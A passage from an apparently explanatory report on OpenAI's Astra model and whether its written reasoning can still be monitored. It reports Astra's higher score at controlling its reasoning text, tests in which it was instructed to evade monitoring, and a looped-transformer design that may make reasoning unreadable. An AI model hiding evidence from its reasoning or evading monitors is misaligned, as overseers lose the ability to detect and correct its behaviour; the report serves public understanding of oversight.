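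Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over that text may be better at keeping evidence out of it.

Astra's design may be part of the explanation. It uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly so it can do more calculation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

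OpenAI's safety overview gives some reasons for caution about the result. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. These findings are reassuring about Astra's behaviour in those tests, but people still need a way to notice if it behaves differently elsewhere.

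OpenAI says that keeping written reasoning monitorable is still a core goal of its research, and Gizmodo reports that it planned additional monitoring of that reasoning when it released Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that checking the written reasoning will very probably be unable to serve its present purpose within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.
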